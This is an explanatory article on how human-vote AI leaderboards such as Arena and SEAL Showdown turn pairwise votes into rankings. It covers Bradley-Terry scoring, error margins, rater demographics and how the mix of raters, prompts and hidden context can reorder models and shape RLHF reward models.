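# Whose preferences AI leaderboards measure, and how the choice of raters changes the rankings

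## How human votes become a model ranking

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models from best to worst. Many leaderboards score models on fixed tests with known answers. Others rely on human raters, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A statistical formula then turns many of these pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Because raters have different preferences, the ranking reflects the raters as well as the models, and it is not obvious how much it reflects each.

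The best-known leaderboard of this sort is Arena, a public website where anyone can vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena, became a company, and is now called Arena. Voters are unpaid. The company sells evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Its ranking for everyday text chat included 9,241,799 votes on 427 models as of November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026).

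### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor types their own prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or rejects both. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the models' names appear only after the vote. This keeps brand loyalty out of the choice. The site then draws two new models. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of the ranking.

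LMArena has said that it shows new models more often to collect data on them quickly, and top-voted models more often because visitors want to use them. As a result, some models have twenty times as many votes as others.

Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from people who came to chat with a single model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena converts 10% of these direct chats into battles between two randomly sampled models. The converted chats include earlier turns of conversation and tend to have longer and harder prompts. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the company that had supplied the earlier turns had an advantage. It corrected for both distortions by adding terms to its formula.

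Arena also discards some votes before it computes the ranking. One filter removes votes where an answer reveals which model wrote it. Another removes users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, on the grounds that they vote arbitrarily. The second filter is a reasonable protection against careless voting, but it means Arena already makes some decisions about whose judgement counts.

### Fitting the scores

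Arena gives each AI model one score and uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, to connect scores with votes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the power of ten is 1 and each side wins half the time. If A leads by 400 points, the power is one tenth and A wins with probability 1/1.1, or about 91% (odds of ten to one).

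| Lead in Elo points | Odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 1.09 to 1 | 52% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

These units are Elo points, named after the chess rating system. Arena fits all its votes together, so their order does not matter, whereas a chess federation typically updates two players' ratings after they play. Arena multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1000 to put them in the same range as chess ratings, a step it describes as purely cosmetic. A score of 1500 means nothing by itself, because adding 200 points to every model's score would not change the predictions.

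In the November text ranking, the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527 points, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, had 1305. The 222-point gap implies that Gemini would win about 78% of comparisons between the two, and Granite about 22%.

Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, a method statisticians call logistic regression. Suppose model A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a lead of about 70 points, so A scores about 70 points above B, and B about 70 above C. That puts A about 141 points above C, and the formula gives A a 69% chance of beating C, even if no rater ever compared them. Arena needs such predictions because raters have never compared many of the 90,951 possible pairs among its 427 models. Those gaps exist because Arena retires old models.

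The inference that A ranks above C can also be wrong. If raters preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A, no three scores could represent all three preferences, and the fitted scores would be a compromise.

**Ties.** The formula allows only wins and losses, so a tie is usually counted as half a win for each model. Arena also publishes a ranking without ties, which shows their effect. In mid-November the leader had 4,273 votes on the standard board and 3,309 on the board without ties, so ties made up about 23% of its total. Removing them increased the leader's advantage over tenth place from 29 points to 36, and over hundredth place from 87 to 113. Half-wins would explain the smaller gaps on the standard board, since each one pulls a result towards 50–50. The order changed slightly too, with one Anthropic model rising from eleventh to ninth. A tie is weak evidence that two models are equally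 good, because a strong model and a mediocre one can both answer an easy question correctly.

Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others. If every vote counts equally when the scores are calculated, those pairs have the most influence on the result. LMArena added a reweighting step to its published code to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly. Such a step generally gives less weight to each vote from an over-represented pair.

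The mix of opponents matters because the Bradley-Terry formula is an approximation. If it were exactly right, any mix would lead to the same scores, given enough votes. But a model might win half its battles against an opponent rated 1500 and only 70% against an opponent rated 1300. The first result implies a score of 1500 and the second a score of about 1447. The model's final score falls between the two, depending on which opponent it met more often, or on the weights that someone chose to correct for this.

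### Margins of error and the gaps at the top

Each published score comes with a 95% confidence interval, which reflects chance variation in the votes collected and narrows as more votes come in. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software package behind the leaderboard, includes a worked example from an older dataset in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29 points, and multiplying that by 1.96, the standard factor for 95%, gives a margin of about 6.5 points either way. The interval therefore runs from 1117.6 to 1130.5.

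Arena uses these intervals to calculate a rank spread, the range of places a model could plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit. The spreads can be very wide. In mid-November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 24th after 3,995 votes, with a rank spread from 9th to 50th.

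Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a loose definition. In mid-November, the leader had a rank spread of 1 to 3 and a score interval of 1516 to 1536, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a spread of 3 to 10 and an interval of 1501 to 1513. They counted as tied because both spreads include third place, even though their score intervals do not overlap. The score intervals are the better guide to whether two particular models differ.

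The Chinese technology news site IT之家 publishes Arena's rankings every week. The scores, margins and vote counts below come from its *AI大模型周榜* (2026) for November 23 to 29. The values in the last column come from applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the published scores.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
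| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
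| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

By this measure, the top-ranked model for everyday chat would beat the tenth about 54% of the time. Third and tenth place are 11 points apart, and most of the models in that range have overlapping intervals. The top ten were even closer in the first week of September, when IT之家 reported a top score of 1507 and none of the ten below 1492. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the time.

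The leading models can differ more than their text scores suggest. On Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, the top ten span 77 points, and first place would beat tenth about 61% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that ranking but is eighth on the text ranking, a point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the board since February. Many models already seem to satisfy most voters in everyday chat, so small differences in how often voters prefer one model to another determine their order.

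This makes the order at the top fragile. If two models are evenly matched and two voters in every hundred switch from one to the other, the result goes from 50–50 to 52–48, a lead of 14 rating points. That is more than the gap between third and tenth place on the late November table.

### What the formula assumes about raters

The Bradley-Terry formula calculates the chance that model A beats model B from their two scores alone, so it assumes that the chance is the same whoever is voting. Suppose that 60% of lawyers prefer A and 60% of teachers prefer B. The formula can give only one probability that A wins, so the fitted value falls between 40% and 60%, depending on how many lawyers and teachers voted. The result is a pooled ranking, which is a single ranking fitted to all the votes together.

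Confidence intervals describe how much a score might move if Arena drew another batch of votes from the same crowd. Another million votes from that crowd would narrow the interval around its average preference, but would not show whether a different crowd has a different average.

Whether the assumption does much harm has to be tested with data. Preference heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people or groups in which answers they prefer, causes problems if the differences are large enough to reorder models and some groups vote much more than others. Random differences in taste between individuals are not a serious problem, because the formula already treats each vote as partly random.

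Arena could add a term to its formula for a rater's country or profession if that information were recorded with each vote. It has already added terms for answer position and shared developer, as well as style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. Outsiders can try such variations on the votes that Arena releases. LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena's current description of its releases, however, mentions only a portion of the voting data.

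The same assumption enters the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects pairwise comparisons from raters and uses them to fit a reward model, a separate AI model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. The standard way to fit it is again the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a rater is more likely to prefer an answer the further its number exceeds the other's. A leaderboard scores each AI model, whereas a reward model scores each answer, including answers that no human has read. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Because this reward model also has no term for the rater, training moves the chatbot towards the average taste of the people who made the comparisons. Sometimes these are the same people who vote on the leaderboard, because LMArena shares part of its data with developers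 to help them improve their models.

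## Who the raters are

Arena lets anyone vote, while two newer leaderboards choose their raters. Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025, using votes from its existing contractors. Prolific runs HUMAINE with paid participants from chosen demographic groups. Scale AI and Prolific both sell access to human raters, so each has a commercial reason to argue that an open voting site is not enough.

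| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who visits the site | Contributors to Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI training work | Members of Prolific's research panel, mainly in the US and UK |
| Reward | Free use of models | Free use of models | Payment |
| Identity checks | No proof of identity; about half of users log in | Verified account, one per person | Verified participants |
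| Known about each rater | Nothing in the released data | Country, education, profession, language, age | Demographic groups |

### Arena's volunteers

Arena describes its voters only in general terms, as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. LMArena has argued that the votes are high quality because nobody pays for them, and that the site attracts specialists whom labelling firms cannot hire. Unpaid voters have little reason to click at random to finish a task, but they are people who have heard of the site and like comparing chatbots, so their tastes may not match those of other chatbot users.

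Published figures about this crowd are scarce. In January 2026 the company said it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, according to *LMArena* on the business news site Pulse 2.0. By June it had 10 million monthly visitors, according to Sacra, an investment research site. The only figure on occupation comes from the notes to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a late 2025 Latent Space podcast interview with the company's chief executive. They put the share of users who work in software at 25%, which is far above the share in any national workforce.

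These figures describe the site's users, who don't always vote. Sacra counts 82 million votes against 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations. If programmers vote more often than other visitors, they cast more than a quarter of the votes.

LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations dating from April to July 2025, but the data cannot establish who the raters are because no field describes the voter. Each record contains the conversation, the two models, the vote, its position in the session and some tags for the type of prompt. The company may hold more information about voters than it releases, since LMArena's *Privacy Policy* covers metadata on where and by whom a piece of content was collected.

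Arena's occupational rankings do not fill this gap, because they sort prompts by subject rather than voters by job. Arena introduced eight of them in November 2025, including "Legal & Government" and "Medicine & Healthcare". A tenant's question about a lease and a solicitor's question about a merger could both count as legal, and the ranking would not distinguish between the two people.

Bloggers have tried to guess the rest. Dataku, for example, estimates that more than 80% of Arena's users are men, but gives no data for this. It also describes users as technical and English-speaking. The claim that they are technical fits the 25% figure, at least loosely. The claim that they speak English is only partly right, because LMArena found prompts in over 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English.

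### Scale AI's contributors

Showdown's raters come from Outlier, where Scale AI pays people to write and judge material for training AI. According to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), contributors also get free access to leading models for personal use through an app called Playground. The app occasionally asks them to compare two answers, and they can skip the question or opt out altogether. In Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Janie Gu, a product manager at Scale AI, described the votes as unpaid. She said contributors see the free access as a perk that would normally cost hundreds of dollars a month.

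Because Scale AI already has records on its contributors, it can say who they are. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives these shares:

| Continent | % | Age | % | Education | % | Language | % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 32.3 | 18–24 | 23.2 | Graduate | 21.3 | English | 64.8 |
| North America | 25.0 | 25–34 | 35.0 | Professional | 35.3 | Spanish | 9.2 |
| Europe | 20.4 | 35–44 | 22.0 | College | 32.0 | Japanese | 3.6 |
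| South America | 11.6 | 45–54 | 12.4 | High school or below | 5.1 | Portuguese | 3.4 |
| Africa | 8.6 | 55 and over | 7.4 | Other | 6.4 | Turkish | 2.3 |
| Oceania | 2.1 | | | | | All others | 16.7 |

The median age is 31. Probably about 57% of users have finished a first degree. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree, but that figure is the total of its top three education groups, including the "College" group (32.0% of users), which it defines as people currently enrolled in a college or university programme. The 57% is the total of the other two groups. Scale AI also reports that 56.6% hold an advanced or professional degree, but its "Professional" group includes people whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree.

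Showdown's users are more international than a panel drawn from one or two countries, but they do not represent the world's population, even though Gu calls the resulting rankings representative. Asia has nearly 60% of the world's people but under a third of Showdown's users. People aged 55 and over make up about a quarter of the world's adults but 7.4% of the users. The published table leaves out sex and income.

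Unlike ordinary chatbot users, many of these raters have presumably been paid to judge AI answers, following written guidelines on what makes a good answer. That experience might make them more careful, but it might also teach them the preferences of the AI developers who wrote the guidelines. Scale AI has not published a comparison that would show whether either effect is large.

### Prolific's participants

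Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes HUMAINE's rater pool as structured around 22 demographic groups in the US and UK, with some participants from other regions, such as Asia-Pacific and the Middle East. The sample is stratified, meaning that Prolific recruits set numbers of people from chosen groups instead of taking whoever arrives. This guarantees enough votes from groups that would be small in an open pool, such as older people. But the people recruited may still not be typical of their groups, because they have all signed up to do online studies for pay.

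### The contractors behind chatbot training

The raters who most affect how chatbots behave may be those whose choices train the chatbots, and the public knows less about these raters. Two papers from 2022 are unusually open about who their raters were.

In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. When two contractors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. Members of a separate group, whose judgements OpenAI did not use for training, agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

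Those agreement rates might well have been lower in a less selected group, because OpenAI had screened applicants for the main group partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. To save money, OpenAI also collected only one contractor's judgment on most comparisons, so the training data showed little of the contractors' disagreement.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited mainly US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later freelancers from Upwork. About twenty people supplied much of the early data. Anthropic did not select workers based on agreement, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 73%, which measures agreement among contractors. Still,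 choosing between two answers at random would produce 50% agreement, so both figures are low enough that the choice of rater could matter a lot.

More recent documents from the same companies contain less detail about raters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) describes the company's work with data platforms whose workers choose between answers, test safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It also commits Anthropic to using only platforms that pay workers fairly. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025) lists material from "human trainers" as one source of training data. Neither gives the number of raters, their countries or how often they agreed. Outsiders can therefore find out more about InstructGPT's roughly 40 raters than about the raters for far more widely used models.

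### Raters also supply the prompts

On Arena and Showdown, the person who judges the answers has usually written the question, so changing the raters also changes the questions.

The mix of prompts that raters submit can reorder models even if everyone has the same taste. Suppose all raters prefer model A on 60% of coding prompts and model B on 60% of other prompts. If three quarters of a crowd's prompts are about coding, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by about 35 Elo points. If only a quarter are about coding, B leads by the same amount.

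Raters on different leaderboards ask for different things. Scale AI classified 12.4% of Showdown prompts as coding and 4.0% as reasoning, and most of the rest were questions, small talk and writing requests. It judged that someone with a high school or undergraduate education could answer most prompts. LMArena classified about a third of Arena prompts as hard in mid-2025, after a substantial rise in both hard and coding prompts. The two companies used different classifiers, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Profession is one reason for such differences. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 580,000 Showdown prompts and found that people in science and engineering mostly brought problems to solve, while legal professionals often wanted help with drafting.

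Raters also don't always write the prompts they judge. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted, so they often had to guess what the customer wanted. Anthropic's workers held their own conversations with the model and chose between replies as they went. Arena's video ranking used to combine both kinds of judgment, because people on the chat service Discord could vote on videos that someone else had requested. Since March 2026, Arena has allowed only the person who wrote the prompt to vote. That person knows best what they were asking for, but may not be the best judge of whether a factual answer is correct.

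### Occasional and heavy voters

A group's share of the raters can differ from its share of the votes. Someone who votes twenty times has twenty times the influence of someone who votes once, so a few enthusiasts could in principle dominate a leaderboard with thousands of raters.

A small group of heavy users does not seem to dominate the voting on Showdown. Scale AI reports that about 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons, and that people with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the total. The demographic table still shows shares of users, not of votes. If younger contributors vote a little more often than older ones, the over-55s, who make up 7.4% of users, cast a smaller share of the votes.

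Arena does not limit how often a person can vote or publish votes per person, so how its votes are spread across people is harder to establish. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2024) reports about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in the site's first three months. That is an average of 2.8 votes per address, but the average gives little information about the heaviest voters, and several people can share one address.

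The 2025 data give votes per session instead. LMArena found that around 70% of votes were the first in their session, while the longest session contained 118. Adding the later votes to a ranking based on first votes alone lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. At least part of this effect comes from the conversation rather than the kind of person who stays. Later votes involve longer conversations, often with earlier answers from other companies' models, and Gemini's decline was smaller when the previous answer had come from another Gemini model.

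### GPT-5 on two leaderboards

In November 2025, the same models finished in different orders on different boards, as we would expect if the rater pool has a large effect. On November 20, Scale AI added OpenAI's GPT-5 to Showdown and reported that users ranked it far below other models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on the result covers 22 entries, including GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, or how much the model works through a problem before it answers. The post also covers GPT-5 Chat, a version without reasoning that OpenAI tuned for conversation.

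*Emerging AI Tools for Literature Review* (2025), a library guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, preserves Arena's top ten from the day before, which includes no version of GPT-5. The last column below gives these models' Arena ranks a year later, when many newer models had pushed them all down.

| Model | Showdown, with style control | Showdown, without | Arena, Nov 19, 2025 | Arena, Nov 22, 2026 |
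|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 92 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 3 | below 10 | 126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 14 | 18 | – | – |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 19 | 18 | – | – |
| GPT-5, high effort | 21 | 20 | below 10 | 113 |

GPT-5 at high effort is joint last on Showdown. Showdown ranks models by the same rule as Arena's best possible rank, which allows ties, so 20 of the other 21 entries clearly beat it. Arena's 2026 table ranks 18 of the 22 Showdown entries, and among those GPT-5 at high effort comes sixth and GPT-5 Chat eighth. Arena has changed its formula and added votes since 2025, so this is only an approximate guide to the order at the time. The gap between sixth and eighth may be chance, but it is much harder to attribute to chance that the same version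 is joint last on Showdown and sixth of 18 on Arena.

The raters are one of several possible causes of the gap between GPT-5's rankings on Showdown and Arena. Scale AI's main entry for GPT-5 used medium effort, OpenAI's default, whereas Arena lists the model at high effort. This difference cannot explain the gap, because GPT-5 did worst on Showdown at high effort. Scale AI concludes that its users like GPT-5 less as effort increases, with or without style control. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because low and medium effort tie for 18th place without style control.

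The interface differed too. Arena's visitors had come to compare models, whereas Showdown interrupts people mid-conversation and shows them two answers, one from the model they were already using. To test whether this mattered, Scale AI asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with twelve other models. GPT-5 still lost to eleven of them, winning 25% to 46% of the votes that were not ties, and narrowly beat OpenAI's o4-mini. With 55 to 84 comparisons per opponent, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points or more, but GPT-5 lost to so many of the models that the interruption is unlikely to be the main reason for its low rank.

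Prompts are a plausible explanation, since OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for coding and for agents that carry out tasks. But in Scale AI's ranking of 18 models, GPT-5 at medium effort did worse on coding prompts, where it came 16th, than on everything else, where it came 14th. Scale AI notes that coding questions in a chat window may not resemble the work OpenAI optimised GPT-5 for.

Adjusting for style changes some models' ranks a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro is joint first on Showdown without style control and 12th with it, because its answers are long and Scale AI corrects for length, as well as for formatting and loading time. GPT-5 does badly with or without these corrections, so they don't explain its position. Formatting could still have hurt it. Scale AI showed models' raw output, and found that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o3 and o4-mini often left out the headings and lists that its users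 like. If GPT-5 did the same, style control would have removed only the estimated average effect of formatting.

GPT-5 Chat offers a clearer comparison in some ways because it has no effort setting. Votes from Scale AI's contributors put it joint first, while votes from Arena's volunteers put it outside the top ten. But the two groups wrote different prompts and saw different answers. Isolating the effect of their tastes would require showing both groups the same answers to the same prompts, and neither company has published such a test.

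## How a change in the mix of raters reorders models

A ranking can change when the mix of raters changes, even if the models and everyone's tastes stay the same. Suppose that raters in group X choose model A over model B 55% of the time, and raters in group Y choose A 40% of the time. If X casts 80% of the votes, A's overall win rate is:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 40% = 52%

By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a lead of about 14 Elo points. If each group casts half the votes, A wins 47.5% and trails by about 17 points. A falls behind when X casts less than two thirds of the votes.

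| X's share of votes | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 35 |
| 80% | 52% | 14 |
| 67% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −17 |
| 20% | 43% | −49 |
| 0% | 40% | −70 |

Changing the mix of raters can flip a head-to-head result only if one group chooses A more than half the time and the other chooses it less than half the time. If Y chose A 51% of the time, A would win with any mix, though its lead would range from 7 to 35 points.

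### How a platform sets the weights

With any number of groups, the pooled win rate is the average of the groups' win rates, weighted by each group's share of the votes. When two models are nearly tied, one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 Elo points. In the example, X's share of the votes falls by 30 percentage points and A's win rate differs by 15 points between the groups, so A's pooled win rate falls by 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points, or about 31 Elo points.

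Groups of equal size can carry unequal weight, because people who vote more often count for more. If X and Y had equally many members but X's members voted four times as often, X would cast 80% of the votes and A would lead. A platform that advertises in a new country or translates its menus can therefore change its ranking while keeping the same formula. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a single score implicitly fixes how much each user and task counts.

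Arena's November text ranking, for example, included 1,006,195 votes on Russian-language prompts, or 11% of the total, although only about 3% of the world's people speak Russian. Arena doesn't claim to weight languages by population, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But the 11% depends on who happened to visit and vote, and a company choosing a chatbot for customers in Mexico would want quite different weights. With a stratified sample, someone has to choose the weights deliberately.

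### Different prompts and different tastes

Two groups can favour different models because they send different prompts, as in the earlier coding example, or because they like different answers to the same prompts. Both explanations fit the figures for X and Y. If everyone prefers A on 60% of coding prompts and 30% of other prompts, this produces those figures if coding makes up five sixths of X's prompts and one third of Y's. The groups could also be sending the same prompts, with X liking A's answers more than Y does.

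Researchers could separate the two by asking each group to judge answers to the other group's prompts. These are the rates at which raters would choose A:

| Who judges | Whose prompts | If only prompts differ | If only tastes differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X's | 55% | 55% |
| X | Y's | 40% | 55% |
| Y | X's | 55% | 40% |
| Y | Y's | 40% | 40% |

Real results would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Both groups would also need to see the same answers, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Even then, the test wouldn't be perfect, since people judging someone else's prompt have to guess what its writer wanted.

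A cheaper approach is to record the rater and the prompt with every vote, then compare groups on similar prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records both for 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 participants, and links each rating to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. But participants chose their own topics, so an analyst has to match prompts by subject, and two prompts on the same subject can still be very different. Arena's public data leave out the voter, so outsiders can use them to study the effect of prompts but not whether different groups have different tastes.

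Arena's own rankings give a rough idea of how much the mix of prompts matters. In the November text ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 6 points overall but trails it by 6 on software prompts, which account for about a third of the votes. Opus 5.5 would therefore need to lead by about 12 points on all other prompts, and the two models would swap places if software's share of the votes rose above two thirds. The published margins of error are about as large as these gaps, so this is only an illustration. It also doesn't isolate the effect of prompts, because the people who send software prompts are probably mostly programmers, whose tastes may differ from those of other raters.

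It doesn't always matter whether raters differ in their tasks or their tastes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as a single hidden "type", because a ranking can serve someone badly for either reason. The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy. Separate rankings for coding and writing would help if groups differ only in their prompts, but not if two lawyers ask the same question about the same contract and want different kinds of answer.

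### Why small differences matter near the top

Demographic traits explain only about 1% of the differences between individual raters, but a difference of that size can be enough to affect a leaderboard. Suppose that half of a rater pool chooses model A 55% of the time and the other half 45%. Knowing which half a rater belongs to would explain 1% of the variation in votes. It would barely help someone predict a single vote, raising their accuracy from 50% to 55%.

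If the first half's share of the votes rises from 50% to 80%, A's win rate rises from 50% to 53%, which adds about 21 Elo points. On Arena's late November text ranking, a gain of 21 points would lift the tenth model to second place, assuming the two halves split the same way between it and each of its rivals. With a smaller split, where the halves chose A 52% and 48% of the time, the same change in mix would add 8 points and lift the tenth model to fifth.

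Individual votes are hard to predict, but most of the variation between people cancels out over thousands of votes. With 4,000 votes between two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error on the win rate is about 1.5 percentage points either way, half the 3-point shift from the change in the mix of raters.

How much a change of raters affects the ranking depends on the gaps between models' scores. No plausible change would put Granite 4.1 8B, 222 points behind the leader, in first place. But the gaps at the top can be tiny. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched older Chatbot Arena data for the votes with the most influence on the order, removed them and refitted the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes, which would be one or two in a dataset of 50,000, changed the top model.

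This is a worst case, because the researchers picked the votes that would affect the ranking most. A real change in the rater pool adds and removes votes much less selectively, so the result is better evidence of how close the top two models were than of what a different crowd would choose. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were much harder to change. They think this is probably because MT-bench uses expert raters and carefully written prompts.

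### What the formula does when it cannot see the rater

Pooling averages the groups' win rates when there are two models, but the result can be less intuitive with three or more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is any information that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data used to fit the scores, such as the rater's identity. They proved that with hidden context, the standard Bradley-Terry method ranks options by their Borda count, assuming unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

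An option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another option. The name comes from an election system that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda devised in 1770, in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Both definitions rank the options in the same order.

The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If raters compare all pairs equally often, an option with more wins overall therefore gets a higher score, no matter which raters those wins came from.

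An example from the proofs of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 100 raters rank three answers as follows:

| Number of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | C |
| 30 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | A |

With two points for a first place and one for a second, the Borda totals are:

- A: 60 × 2 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 130
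- C: 30 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 50

B wins, although 60% of raters put A first and only 30% put B first. A would also beat each of the others 60–40 in a direct vote, but B comes out ahead because 90% of raters prefer it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes puts B about 25 Elo points above A. This gap predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

Whether B's win is a bad outcome is debatable. No rater put B last, while 40% put A last, and a company that can offer only one chatbot might reasonably prefer the answer that fewer people dislike. A would win under other voting rules. A developer who uses the standard formula has picked one voting rule over the others, perhaps without realising it.

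The winner here depends on both the mix of raters and the choice of comparisons. If the group that puts A first grew from 60% to 64%, with the others shrinking in proportion, A would win. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the Borda result to data in which some options appear more often than others. They show that the winner can depend on those frequencies even with unlimited data. In our example, B comes first only because it beats C so often. If C made up less than a quarter of the sampled answers instead of a third, A would come first even with the same raters.

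Pairwise comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from poorer families. For a minority, that information might determine whether they can afford college. Every vote counts equally, so training on them teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

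Shirali and colleagues give a similar example with summaries. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The example assumes satisfaction scores that average 1.33 points for long summaries, 1.33 for short ones and 1 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries win the Borda count, because they beat each of the other lengths about 50.3% of the time. A chatbot trained on these votes would favour medium summaries, even though no group strongly prefers them.

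No formula can fully solve this using the same anonymous votes. If half of raters prefer A and half prefer B, the votes look the same whether A's supporters care more or B's do. Still, these hidden differences often don't distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted order matches average satisfaction when individual tastes vary randomly and in the same way for every option. The ranking can be distorted when the differences follow a pattern, such as one group caring a great deal about one particular answer.

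The researchers also tested the effect of hidden context on reward models, using comparisons from Anthropic. Half the labels marked the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, and the training data did not indicate which standard applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. This shows that a reward model can learn a mixture of standards without any record of who applied which. The experiment cannot show how large the effect of demographics is, because it varied the labelling standard rather than the kind of person, and GPT-3.5 supplied half the labels.

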